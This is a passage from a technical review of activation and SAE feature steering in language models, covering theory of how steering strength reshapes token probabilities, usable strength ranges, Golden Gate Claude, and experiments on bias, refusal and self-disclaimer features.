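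The first theorem describes how each token's probability changes as strength increases. The probability keeps rising for the target tokens with the largest push and keeps falling for the off-target tokens with the smallest push. Every other token's probability rises to a single peak and then falls, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues call a *bump*. Every off-target peak occurs at a lower strength than every target peak. An off-target peak may lie at a negative strength, in which case the token's probability only falls as strength increases from zero. Taimeskhanov and colleagues infer that there is a useful middle range, where the target words have become more likely but the model has not yet narrowed its output to a few tokens.

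The second theorem adds up the tokens of a concept. Let $F$ be the total probability of the target concept. Then

$$\frac{dF}{d\alpha} = F(1-F)\,\big(\mu_{\text{in}} - \mu_{\text{out}}\big)$$

where $\mu_{\text{in}}$ is the average push on the tokens inside the concept and $\mu_{\text{out}}$ the average push on the rest. The difference is always positive for the target concept, so its total probability rises at every strength. If the difference were constant, the curve would be an exact sigmoid, the S-shaped curve of the logistic function. In general it drifts, which stretches the curve. In the three-token example it grows from 2.1 towards 3 as A replaces B, but the combined probability of A and B still climbs steadily from 0.10 to nearly 1.

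If a concept's tokens all have smaller pushes than the rest of the vocabulary, its probability keeps falling as strength rises. If a concept includes neither the token with the largest push nor the one with the smallest, Taimeskhanov and colleagues say its probability returns to the unsteered value at high strength, but the limit in their theorem is zero.

The third theorem is about the cost of steering. It uses *cross-entropy*, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. For small strengths, the increase is

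$$\Delta\mathrm{CE}(\alpha) \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2} \sum_j \pi_j\, \mathrm{Var}_j(M)$$

where $\pi_j$ is how often context $j$ occurs and $\mathrm{Var}_j(M)$ is the variance of the pushes under the model's own probabilities in that context. This is the same half-variance that governs KL divergence at low strength, and in a perfectly trained model the two quantities are equal on average. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering always makes predictions worse, although the damage from a small push is very small. That conclusion relies on perfect training, which puts the unsteered model exactly at the bottom of the curve. If a model slightly underestimates how often joyful words occur, a small push towards joy should improve its predictions.

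### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues looked for these patterns in eleven models, from a one-layer transformer with 9 million parameters to versions of GPT-2, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Llama 2 and Mistral with up to 8 billion. They steered towards twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying, medicine and mathematics. For each concept, Gemma 3 12B wrote 500 texts expressing it. In the main experiments, they compared these with 500 texts the steered model wrote from an empty prompt. They then added the resulting vector at every token of the prompt, usually in a middle layer.

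To test the first theorem, the researchers tracked the eight tokens that were most probable at a strength of 200. As strength increased, the probability of most of these tokens rose and then fell, while a few rose throughout. The tokens fitted the concept with middle-layer steering, such as "ecstatic" and "laughter" for joy, but were less often related to it with early-layer steering. Because the researchers chose tokens by their rank at 200, the plots leave out any word that peaked early and had dropped far down the list by then, so they may understate how much the vocabulary changes.

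The theory implies that the tokens with the largest log-odds dominate at high strength. This held when the researchers steered the last layer, but often failed when they steered intermediate layers. The layers after the intervention evidently change the push, so the bumps in those experiments may not come only from competition under a constant push.

To test the second theorem, Taimeskhanov and colleagues sampled 32 completions of each of 12 prompts at every strength and asked Gemma 3 12B whether the concept was present. The curves of concept presence against strength were mostly sigmoid, and they call the prediction "partially verified". Results were more erratic for early layers, less consistent for Llama 2, and less clean for lying than for joy. At some strengths, the most probable token was sometimes a dash or a full stop, and the output degenerated.

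In another kind of failure, the curve rose, dipped and rose again. In Gemma 3 1B steered towards evil, the early rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge model had counted as evil. A stricter prompt for the judge, with examples of related words that should not count, removed most of the false rise. Of three other judge models tried on the main curves, the two instruction-tuned ones gave similar sigmoids, and the third, a small base model, gave unreliable results.

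The original judge accepted any word linked to the concept, so the curves show how often words related to joy or evil appear, whether or not the text makes sense. Sampling also hides small changes in probability. A group of words can become ten times as likely and still be too rare to appear in a few hundred completions, so sampling may account for part of the flat start of a curve.

The third theorem has the most consistent evidence. In all the models, cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text followed a U shape around zero strength.

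Gupta and Shenk (2026), in *Time in the Residual Stream*, found a much cleaner sigmoid in the output of a classifier. They steered seven models from short towards long time horizons and applied the classifier to the final layer to estimate the probability of "long". A two-parameter logistic curve fitted almost perfectly, with a median $R^2$ of 0.99999 over 468 fits. But the classifier uses a logistic function to turn a linear score into a probability, so its output follows a sigmoid whenever the internal state moves steadily along the classifier's direction. The fits show that the final state moved in a regular way over the tested range, from no steering to a coefficient of 1, but not what the model would have written.

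### What carries over to SAE features

The theory covers difference-of-means vectors, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues leave SAE features to future work. The reweighting formula itself does not depend on where a vector came from. If the path from the intervention to the logits is linear, a shift $\delta$ along a feature's decoder direction $d_j$ gives each token a push of

$$M_z = (W_U d_j)_z$$

per unit of shift, where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. Tokens then compete just as A, B and C do.

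The guarantee that the target concept rises steadily does not extend to SAE features. It depends on the vector coming from texts about the concept, in a model where every word of the concept is more likely in those texts. An SAE feature's decoder direction is not built that way, so it may promote some word outside the feature's label more strongly than the words inside it. The total probability of the label's words can then rise and later fall as strength increases.

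Many output labels are already based on a list of the tokens a feature promotes or suppresses. VocabProj, a method from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, applies the model's final normalization to the decoder direction, multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, and gives the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens to a language model that writes the label. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) uses a similar projection to shortlist features that control reasoning strategies. A feature qualifies if enough of its ten highest-scoring tokens are keywords for the strategy and their scores exceed a threshold.

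Such a list does not account for strength. In the three-token example, it would put A first, although B gains more probability than A at every strength up to about 2. The list also relies on the assumption that a direction has the same meaning in a middle layer as in the last layer, where the unembedding matrix is normally applied. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, calls this the technique's main limitation, and the mismatch between log-odds and dominant tokens at intermediate layers is a reason to take it seriously.

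Running the model avoids that assumption but requires choosing a strength. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' second method, TokenChange, clamps a feature at one value on 32 random prompts and averages the change in each token's logit. Logits are a sensible choice because changes in them, unlike changes in probability, rank the tokens in the same order at every strength under a constant push. In a real model, the order may still depend on the clamp value.

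*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) instead scores features by rank and probability. The method steers with a factor of 10 after the prompt "In my experience," and measures how far the highest-ranked of the tokens selected by the projection has risen. Because only that token counts, a feature can still score well when one word for a concept has displaced another. But testing a single factor cannot show whether a low-scoring feature would have scored high at a factor of 3.

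*Scaling Monosemanticity* clamps different features at different strengths, and each feature's effect changes with strength in its own way. The resulting descriptions are therefore hard to compare across features, even if each is accurate at the strength used.

### Steering as a shift in belief

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, reach a similar curve from a different starting point. They describe a model's behaviour as a choice between two concepts, such as a psychopathic persona and its absence, and use *belief* for the probability that the model gives to each. In Bayesian terms, steering changes the prior odds of the persona, and examples in the prompt add evidence for it. With steering strength $m$ and $N$ examples, the model is

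$$\log\frac{p(\text{persona})}{p(\text{not persona})} = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\kappa}$$

Here $b$ is the starting log-odds, $a$ is the fixed amount that each unit of steering adds to the log-odds, and $\gamma$ and $\kappa$ describe how quickly evidence accumulates from examples in the prompt, with each further example counting for less. Because steering adds to the log-odds linearly, the probability follows a sigmoid as steering strength increases. If a persona starts at a probability of 0.01 and each unit of steering adds 2 to its log-odds, three successive units take it to 0.07, 0.36 and 0.80. Adding examples to the prompt moves the steep part of the curve to a lower steering strength.

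Bigelow and colleagues tested this on five persona datasets of 1,000 statements each. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say each statement, and measured the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" at 29 steering strengths and with 25 different numbers of examples. After fitting the four parameters to part of the data, they predicted the rest with an average correlation of 0.98. The fits were about as good for Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama. The correlation fell to 0.87 for concepts the models already favoured, such as an interest in science.

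These results are strong but cover a limited range. The researchers held out neighbouring strengths in groups of two or three, so most of the predictions interpolate between strengths used in the fit. Each data point is an average over 100 sampled prompts and reveals little about any single prompt. For Llama-3.1-8B, the sigmoid held for strengths between −3 and 3 on three of the datasets and between −1.5 and 1.5 on the other two, and at much larger strengths the answers drifted towards chance. Steering had no clear effect in another model, phi-4-mini-instruct. All the vectors were differences of means, and Bigelow and colleagues leave SAE features for future tests.

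When there are only two possible answers, adding $am$ to the log-odds is the same as multiplying one answer's weight by $e^{am}$. A sigmoid in the strength therefore fits both a shift in belief and a constant push on a word equally well. The design of the datasets better distinguishes these explanations, because "Yes" matches the persona for half of the statements and "No" matches it for the other half. A vector that only promoted "Yes" would make the persona-matching answer less likely on the second half. To raise that answer's probability on both halves, later layers have to turn the same added vector into a push toward different words depending on the statement, which a fixed list of pushes cannot describe.

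A steering vector can promote an answer's letter more than its meaning. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from multiple-choice questions about whether a behaviour was taboo, normal or expected in its setting, with the answers always labelled A, B and C in that order. They then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors. When A stood for normal, B for expected and C for taboo, steering still shifted the log-likelihood margin by 3.07 towards the target answer's original letter, and by 0.97 away from the target's meaning. The letter effect was larger than the meaning effect under all five reassignments.

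On a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the letter effect was again larger overall, though not in Qwen. On a third task, about moral judgements of actions, the effect mostly followed the meaning. A vector that seems to promote a concept can therefore be promoting a token that happened to stand for that concept when the researchers built the vector.

### One concept, changing words

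A steering vector that acts on a concept can still promote different words for it as strength changes. If B is "happy" and A is "ecstatic", the label "joy" is correct at every strength in the three-token table, while the label "happy" fits well at $\alpha = 2$ but poorly at $\alpha = 4$. A broad output label can therefore stay accurate when a change in strength makes a narrow one inaccurate, even though both describe the same fixed vector.

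A steady rise is no evidence for a broad label if a researcher looked at the outputs first and then chose a label wide enough to cover them. Under a constant push, if tokens are ranked from the highest push to the lowest, the total probability of those above any cutoff rises at every strength, because their average push is always higher than that of the tokens below. Every direction, even a random one, therefore has some group of words whose probability rises steadily. The result also depends on where the label's boundary lies. In Gemma 3 1B, a stricter reading of "evil" gave a different curve for the same vector.

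To use a concept's total probability as evidence, a researcher should fix the words or the judging rules before steering and measure across a range of strengths. Plotting the log-odds between individual words against strength then helps separate two explanations for a change in vocabulary. A straight line means the words are competing for probability under a constant push. If the line bends or turns back, the push itself has changed, which competition cannot explain. A changing push may also be why some text changes voice while staying coherent.

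## What happens at very large values

The best-known steering result comes from a very large value. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits site on May 21, 2024, reports the effect of clamping the feature that activates on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum activation on the SAE's training texts. When asked about its physical form, Claude 3 Sonnet normally answers that it is an AI model and has none. With the feature clamped, it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described the bridge as its body.

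*Golden Gate Claude*, Anthropic's announcement of a 24-hour public demonstration, gives more examples. The steered model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll when asked how to spend $10. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

Templeton and colleagues usually had to push a feature beyond its natural range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because a feature is normally active together with several related ones, whereas steering raises it alone. Setting a feature about inner conflict to twice its natural maximum was enough to make the model reveal a word it had claimed to forget, but their example with a feature for scam emails required ten times the maximum. At around a hundred times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

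### How a large push takes over the state

The nonsense output has a geometric cause. Suppose the residual vector has length 100, and an experimenter adds a vector at right angles to it. The next normalization step rescales the sum to a standard length, here also 100.

| Length of push | Length of sum | Original state after rescaling | Push after rescaling | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100.5 | 99.5 | 10.0 | 6° |
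| 100 | 141.4 | 70.7 | 70.7 | 45° |
| 1,000 | 1,005.0 | 10.0 | 99.5 | 84° |

The push of 10 leaves the original state almost intact, but the push of 1,000 reduces it to a tenth of its former size. Everything the state carried about the prompt shrinks with it, including the topic, the grammar of the sentence so far, and the user's question. Later layers that don't respond to weak readouts may then fail to detect these features at all. Such a state rarely if ever occurs on ordinary text, so training did not prepare the later layers for it.

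The plateau that Heimersheim and Mendel found in GPT-2 small ended at a rotation of about 40°, which in this example takes a push of about 84. If other models and layers behaved similarly, a push strong enough to leave the plateau would already shrink the rest of the state by about a quarter.

### The limit does not depend on the prompt

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove where this process ends. Let $h$ be the original state at some token position, $\alpha v$ the added vector, and $R(\alpha)$ the sum of everything that the later layers add. With $\mathrm{LN}$ for the final normalization and $W_U$ for the unembedding matrix, the steered logits are

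$$y(\alpha) = W_U\, \mathrm{LN}\big(h + \alpha v + R(\alpha)\big)$$

Every later layer normalizes its input before processing it. However long the residual vector becomes, the layer receives an input of standard size and can add only a limited amount, so $R(\alpha)$ stays bounded. The original state $h$ is fixed, and only $\alpha v$ keeps growing. After the final normalization, nothing else is left:

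$$y(\alpha) \to W_U\, \mathrm{LN}(v) \quad \text{as } \alpha \to +\infty$$

For large negative strengths, the limit is the same expression with $-v$ in place of $v$. Neither limit depends on $h$, so in each one, at the positions where the experimenter adds the vector, the model gives the same next-token probabilities after every prompt. The cross-entropy curves in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' experiments are U-shaped near zero but level off at high strength, because once the predictions no longer depend on the text, more steering cannot make them much worse.

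In the simplified model without layers, the tokens with the largest push eventually get all the probability as the feature's strength increases. In a real transformer, the final normalization caps the logits, so the probability can remain spread over several tokens even in the limit.

The output probably stops depending on the prompt well before it reaches the limit. Once $\alpha v$ is much longer than $h$, the later layers receive nearly the same input whatever the prompt was, but what they add, $R(\alpha)$, may still be large compared with $\alpha v$. The text then depends on how the later layers process an input that is almost entirely $\alpha v$. The input to the unembedding is almost entirely $\alpha v$ only when $\alpha v$ is also much longer than $R(\alpha)$.

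VocabProj, a labelling method from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, computes this limit for an SAE feature from the weights. An experiment at an extreme enough strength therefore reproduces a list of tokens that a researcher could have computed without running the model.

### A usable range in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (Durmus et al., 2024) measured how far steering can go before it damages the model. The researchers tested 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet, most related to social bias or politics, at nine strengths between −20 and 20. They describe steering as adding a constant along the feature's direction but refer to *Scaling Monosemanticity* for the details, so the strengths are presumably multiples of each feature's maximum activation.

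The researchers tested the model's general abilities with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research. Accuracy held up fairly well at strengths between −5 and 5 and fell steeply outside that range, in some cases until the model became unusable. To the researchers' surprise, the range was about the same for all 29 features. This suggests that the damage depends more on the size of the push than on the concept, as the geometry predicts. But the study tested only nine strengths, too few to locate the edge of the range precisely, and did not include arbitrary directions for comparison.

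Within the usable range, the researchers measured bias with BBQ, a benchmark that covers nine kinds of social bias. They measured political leanings with multiple-choice questions on abortion and immigration. The table shows how the results changed as the strength rose from −5 to 5.

| Feature | What the researchers measured | Change (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias score | +10 |
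| Gender bias awareness | Age bias score | +13 |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-abortion answers | +50 |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-immigration answers | +21.6 |
| Immigrants taking jobs | Anti-immigration answers | +3.9 |
| Left-wing ideologies | Anti-abortion answers | −47 |
| Left-wing ideologies | Anti-immigration answers | −25 |
| Discrimination awareness | Anti-immigration answers | −25 |
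| Political neutrality | Anti-abortion answers | +18 |
| Political neutrality | Anti-immigration answers | +24 |

Many of the effects match the features' labels. The neutrality feature, for example, moved anti-abortion answers from 32 percent to an even 50 percent. Raising a feature for multiple perspectives from 0 to 5 lowered the overall BBQ bias score by about 3 percent, age bias by 17 percent, and disability bias by 7 percent, without reducing accuracy on the benchmark. A feature for neutrality and impartiality reduced all nine kinds of bias but also slightly reduced accuracy.

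Other effects would have been hard to predict. The anti-abortion feature changed answers about immigration more than five times as much as the feature for immigrants taking jobs did. The gender feature raised gender bias, although its label includes the word "awareness," and it raised age bias more. The labels describe the inputs that activate a feature, and as Anthropic points out, they need not indicate whether the feature increases or reduces bias.

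Some of these side effects may come from associations in the model that have little to do with steering. Durmus (2024), in *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, reports that with ordinary prompts, the model gave anti-immigration answers to 16 percent of questions when told that it generally supported abortion rights and to 51 percent when told that it generally opposed abortion. If the model has learned that certain opinions go together, any method that changes one is likely to change the others.

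The numbers are also rough, because the researchers sampled only ten answers per question. They steered the model while it read the question as well as while it answered, so a feature may have changed how the model understood the question.

In one set of sample answers, the model stopped following the prompt at a high steering value. The researchers asked Claude to complete a sentence beginning "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, it offered several endings, some with "he" and some with "she". With the gender bias feature at 5, it completed the sentence with "she" and added a comment on the history of nursing as a female profession. At 12, it ignored the request and wrote in slightly broken English about the shortage of men in elementary school teaching, which still fit the feature's topic but had nothing to do with the nurse. A single example proves little, but this one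 is consistent with steering starting to override the prompt.

### Narrower ranges in Llama models

An experimenter who tried to repeat the Golden Gate demonstration in the small open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using an Eiffel Tower feature from the middle of the network, found a much narrower range of usable strengths. The feature's maximum natural activation was 4.77. When the experimenter added 8 along the feature's direction and asked "Who are you?", the model answered as if it were a large metal structure, but at 11 it produced repetitive gibberish. When the prompt asked for business ideas, adding 8 had no obvious effect, and adding 11 produced a clear mention of the tower. No single strength worked well for both prompts.

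Across 50 prompts, the best strength was about half the typical length of the residual vector in that layer, or roughly twice the feature's maximum activation. At higher strengths, mentions of the tower began to disappear and the answers turned into strings such as "E E E E", presumably the first piece of "Eiffel". Even at the best strength, the answers averaged only 1.03 out of 2 for including the concept and 0.78 for fluency.

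In this model, clamping brought the tower into more answers than adding did, without making them less fluent. *AxBench*, by contrast, found clamping less effective in Gemma models. Clamping may have worked better here because the feature becomes active on its own once the model starts writing about the tower, so adding a constant raises its activation too far, while clamping does not. This is a guess, and it does not explain why Gemma would behave differently.

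In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) measured how steering affects a model's answers when software chooses the strength. They tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that turns a request such as "be funny" into target values for several SAE features. They applied 14 such requests to two Llama models answering 171 MMLU questions and compared the results with those from putting the request in the prompt. A language model graded the answers for the requested behaviour on a scale from 0 to 5 and for coherence on a five-point scale.

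| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, prompting | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66% |
| Llama 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46% |
| Llama 70B, prompting | 3.11 | 4.94 | 87% |
| Llama 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73% |

Steering produced the requested behaviour somewhat more strongly, but accuracy fell by 20 percentage points in the smaller model and 13 in the larger. The drop varied widely between requests. In the smaller model, accuracy was 61 percent when Auto Steer made the answers concise and 32 percent when it made them humorous. Sprejer and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it lacked the required answer tag, so missing tags account for part of the drop.

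The experiment tested only one strength, so it gives limited evidence about a usable range. A weaker setting might have kept most of the behaviour with fewer side effects. However, there may be little room for compromise, because the behaviour scores clustered at 1 and 5, meaning that a request usually either failed or succeeded completely on a given question.

### Equal numbers are not equal doses

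Claude 3 Sonnet wrote fluently about the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times the feature's maximum activation, while the small Llama model almost always broke down at a strength of 20, just over four times the maximum of its Eiffel Tower feature. Some or all of this apparently large difference in robustness could come from the units. Researchers state strength in at least three ways: as a raw coefficient, as a multiple of the feature's maximum activation, and as a fraction of the residual vector's length.

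The example below converts each kind of instruction into a fraction of the vector's length. The angle in brackets is how far the state rotates if the push is at right angles to it.

| Instruction | Maximum activation 4, vector length 100 | Maximum activation 40, vector length 100 | Maximum activation 40, vector length 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 20 | 0.2 (11°) | 0.2 (11°) | 0.05 (3°) |
| Raise to 5 times the maximum | 0.2 (11°) | 2.0 (63°) | 0.5 (27°) |
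| Add half the vector's length | 0.5 (27°) | 0.5 (27°) | 0.5 (27°) |

"Five times the maximum" varies even more here than a raw coefficient, because it also depends on how active the feature gets in natural text. The unit is convenient for measuring how far an experiment goes beyond the feature's natural range, but it doesn't show how much of the original state is left.

In the Llama experiment, ten times the maximum would have been about three times the length of the residual vector. The corresponding figure for Claude is unknown. Templeton and colleagues rescaled Claude's states before training their SAEs so that the average squared length equalled the number of dimensions in the residual stream, but *Scaling Monosemanticity* does not disclose the size of the model. If the Golden Gate feature's maximum was a twentieth of the length of a typical state, clamping it at ten times the maximum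 would have added only half that length, which is about the amount that worked best in Llama.

Of the three units, the fraction of the vector's length is closest to what normalization acts on, and it can clarify apparent differences between layers. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found that steered outputs from Gemma-2-2B collapsed at layer 24 but not at layer 22. They attribute this to the length of the residual vector, about 188 at layer 24 and 75 at layer 22, which they say made the same coefficient act with about 2.5 times as much force at layer 24. But if the force grew in proportion to the vector's length, it was the same fraction of that length in both layers, and the collapse needs another explanation. One possibility is that few layers remain after layer 24 to process the disturbance.

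Even equal fractions need not have equal effects, because the model is more sensitive to some directions than to others.

### Features in crowded regions need a smaller push

Khan and colleagues tried to predict those differences from the SAE's weights. They selected features that are more active on harmful requests than on neutral text and added each one at strengths from 0.25 to 20 while the model responded to 100 harmful requests. They defined a feature's threshold as the lowest strength that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. They measured a feature's crowding as the average cosine similarity between its decoder direction and those of its 50 nearest neighbours in the SAE.

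Features in crowded regions tended to have lower thresholds. In Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, the rank correlation between crowding and threshold was −0.55 (−1 would be a perfect inverse ordering) over the 73 features that reached the threshold. It was −0.29 at layer 20 and −0.51 at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, and about −0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B.

The proposed mechanism is that a push along one feature also moves the state along similar features. If two decoder directions have cosine similarity $c$, adding $\alpha$ along one moves the state by $\alpha c$ along the other. In Gemma-2-9B, the average similarity of a tested feature to its closest neighbour was 0.40, so a push of 10 along the feature also moved the state by about 4 along the neighbour. When the neighbours also promote refusal, the model refuses sooner. Khan and colleagues use the average direction of the selected features as a stand-in for refusal.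 The neighbours of easily steered features were 3.4 times as closely aligned with that direction, which is consistent with the proposed mechanism.

The relationship is useful for ranking features but poor at predicting their actual thresholds. Most features in Gemma-2-2B crossed the threshold at strengths of 2, 3 or 5, the only values tested in that part of the range, and a regression on the geometric measures explained almost none of the variation. In Qwen3-8B, crowding did not predict the thresholds of responsive features, and the features that never reached the threshold were in more crowded regions, the opposite of the pattern elsewhere. Khan and colleagues detected refusals by searching for set phrases, which found only 57.5 percent of the refusals that an independent judge identified. At a strength of 20, the phrase search matched the judge's verdict on only half of the answers.

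If the mechanism is right, a large push on one feature also pushes many others. Suppose a neighbour influences the output once the state has moved by 3 along its direction. With an average similarity of 0.21 to the 50 nearest neighbours, as in Gemma-2-9B, a push of 10 moves the state by about 2.1 along a typical neighbour's direction, so only the closest few influence the output. A push of 100 moves it by about 21, so a typical neighbour does too. The Golden Gate feature's neighbours include features for Alcatraz Island, Governor Gavin Newsom and the Hitchcock film *Vertigo*, so clamping it to ten times its maximum probably added many other San Francisco concepts along with the bridge.

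### Pure meaning or a bare direction

On an optimistic view, raising a feature to an extreme value isolates its meaning. Ordinary text mixes the influence of hundreds of active features, so when a researcher raises one until it outweighs the rest, whatever the model writes must come from that feature. A sceptic would reply that the experiment has destroyed the conditions in which the feature normally operates, and that the output shows only which tokens lie closest to the feature's direction.

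At the limit, the sceptical reply is correct, because the formula leaves out the later layers, through which a middle-layer feature normally affects the output. The tokens at the limit can still be related to the concept. At a strength of 200, Taimeskhanov and colleagues' vector for mathematics gave high probability to "algebra", "geometric" and "Pythagorean", and their medical vector to "cardiovascular" and "clinical". The result for their lying vector was less clear, with "thieves" and "absurd" but also "truth" and "spiritual". Related words are evidence that the direction is related to the concept, but they do not establish what the feature does in a working model.

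The famous demonstrations were not at this limit, and the prompt still affected the output. The steered Claude recommended paying the bridge toll because someone had asked how to spend $10, and it wrote a love story because someone had asked for one. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports a stronger case, involving a feature for addition. When the feature was clamped at five times its maximum, the model read a short program that multiplies 1 by 2, answered 3, and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs. A fixed list of promoted tokens could not account for this, since the answer depended on the numbers in the prompt and on the model's ability to add them. The result is good evidence that later layers use the feature to represent addition, and it could be obtained only at a strength that still let the model use the rest of the prompt.

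Testing a feature outside its natural range also doesn't show what the feature does inside that range. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, accepts that the Golden Gate feature corresponds to the bridge at very high activation, but notes that Anthropic's own automated ratings mark the bridge as irrelevant to a typical text where the feature is active. The post compares naming the feature after the bridge to calling water "the drowning liquid", which is accurate in extreme cases but misleading in the rest.

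Templeton and colleagues noted that weak activations are less specific and also occur for other bridges and tourist attractions. They were not very worried about this, because the strongest activations have the most influence on the model's behaviour. That is a reasonable argument for focusing on activations near the natural maximum, but it does not extend to ten times that maximum, which the feature never reached on the SAE's training texts.

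Researchers can check whether a strong intervention has gone too far by changing the prompt. If unrelated prompts produce the same text, and its most probable tokens match the list computed from the weights, the experiment reveals almost nothing beyond that list. To choose a strength, Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the point where the output degenerates or stops depending on the prompt, then searching only below it for the strength that brings out the concept best within a fixed limit on the rise in cross-entropy. This procedure relies on the same concept becoming more prominent as strength rises towards that point. For SAE features, researchers need to check this at several strengths, because the text can change subject while remaining fluent and responsive to the prompt.

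## One feature, different coherent outputs at different strengths

A feature would count against the stable-meaning hypothesis if changing its strength switched the output from one kind of sensible text to another, but not if high strength only made the text break down. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen looked for such switches in small chat models and found a fairly clear one in Gemma-2-2B and a doubtful one in Qwen3-1.7B. The Qwen case looked stronger in the first version of the study, posted in May 2026, than in the July revision, which added a better test for repetitive text.

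### Models talking about themselves

The study used the chat versions of Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model answered twenty introspective prompts, such as "what fascinates you?", and twenty practical ones about things like recipes and car repairs. In all three models, the introspective answers repeatedly used a small set of words. Qwen wrote about the philosophy of mind, Gemma explained that an AI is not a human, and Llama wrote about both popular science and the abilities of AI.

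Using one SAE per model, the researchers ranked features by how much more active they were on these typical answers than on the model's other answers. They labelled the top features based on the answers that activated them most. They then steered the model with a feature by adding a multiple of its decoder direction at every token of the prompt and the answer. Most steering experiments used the same six prompts, three introspective and three practical.

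The strengths ran up to 1,000 in either direction for Qwen, 400 for Gemma and 10 for Llama. As shares of the average residual vector on the prompts, these are 63, 52 and 29 percent, so the steering was much weaker for Llama than for the other two. Llama's SAE learned its features from the chat model itself, while the SAEs for Qwen and Gemma learned theirs from the base models, before chat training, so their directions may fit the chat models less well.

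### Steady response, switch and breakdown

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen sort features by their dose-response curves, which plot the output effect against steering strength. In a steady response, the measured wording keeps moving in one direction. In a *switch*, the curve reverses while the text at the turning point stays coherent. In a breakdown, the curve reverses because the text has degenerated.

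Two Qwen features, previously labelled "humans creating art" and "metaphysical questions", illustrate the difference. At each strength, the researchers counted how many of 72 answers contained any of eight philosophical words, such as "consciousness" or "reality", and how many a standard detector flagged as degenerate.

| Strength | Art feature: philosophical words | Art feature: degenerate | Metaphysics feature: philosophical words | Metaphysics feature: degenerate |
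|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 0.0% | 6.9% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| −500 | 9.7% | 1.4% | 18.1% | 0.0% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.0% | 48.6% | 0.0% |
| +500 | 98.6% | 0.0% | 51.4% | 4.2% |
| +1,000 | 91.7% | 5.6% | 1.4% | 88.9% |

The art feature's effect increases steadily with strength, apart from a small drop at the highest strength, where a few answers were degenerate. With the metaphysics feature, philosophical words become more common and then almost vanish at +1,000, where nearly nine in ten answers were degenerate. This is a breakdown, though counting only the philosophical words would make it look like a switch to a different coherent output.

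### The Qwen disclaimer feature

The main Qwen example is a feature the researchers labelled "AI self-disclaimer". They asked the model about its identity and counted how many of the 96 answers at each strength contained a disclaimer. The table's last column gives the variety of words in the answers, relative to the unsteered model's answers to the same prompts.

| Strength | Answers with a disclaimer | Relative word variety |
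|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 3.1% | 0.58 |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0.94 |
| 0 | 87.5% | 1.00 |
| +500 | 34.4% | 0.46 |
| +1,000 | 0% | 0.16 |

Disclaimers become more common as the feature's strength rises from −1,000 to 0. At +500 they become much rarer, and the model often answers in a contemplative, philosophical voice instead, so the feature does not simply promote disclaimers. The standard detector flagged none of the answers at +500, and the first version of the paper described the new voice as coherent.

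The word-variety figures weaken that description. At +500, the answers had less than half their normal variety. The researchers counted an answer as *intact* if it repeated no five-word sequence and at least 60 percent of its words were distinct. Only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 passed, compared with 86 of 96 at −500. Qwen clearly moves towards a contemplative voice, but the evidence that it can write good text in that voice comes from about a dozen answers.

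### How the detectors missed repetitive text

The standard detector flags an answer if it is shorter than 20 characters, contains the same word at least six times in a row, or contains the same character at least 21 times in a row. It therefore misses answers that keep reusing the same phrases with a few words in between.

The main new measure was the type-token ratio, the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words. The researchers divided the average ratio for the steered answers by the average for the unsteered ones. In one experiment with several features at once, the answers to practical prompts had about a third of their normal variety, but the detector flagged none of them. In another, variety was almost normal, at 0.95 times the unsteered average, but the detector flagged 31 percent of the answers. Each measure therefore detects a kind of failure that the other misses.

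They had also measured how surprising each steered answer was to the unsteered model, expecting nonsense to be surprising. Repetitive nonsense was in fact less surprising than a real change of voice, because repeated phrases are easy to predict. Answers from the disclaimer feature at +500 were 6.8 times as surprising as normal ones, while strings of single words separated by commas were only 1.3 times as surprising. Using surprise to filter out bad text would therefore discard the changes of voice and keep much of the repetition.

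Word variety is an imperfect measure too, because longer texts repeat more words and numbered instructions repeat phrases as part of their format. The researchers chose the 60 percent threshold by looking at examples and have not checked it against human ratings.

### The "we" voice in Gemma

The Gemma feature has a similar label, covering disclaimers and comparisons with humans. The model's voice changes at negative strengths, where it starts to refer to itself as "we". The model gave 36 answers to introspective prompts at each strength.

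| Strength | Answers with a disclaimer | Answers in the "we" voice | Flagged as degenerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −400 | 2.8% | 100% | 13.9% |
| −200 | 61.1% | 100% | 0% |
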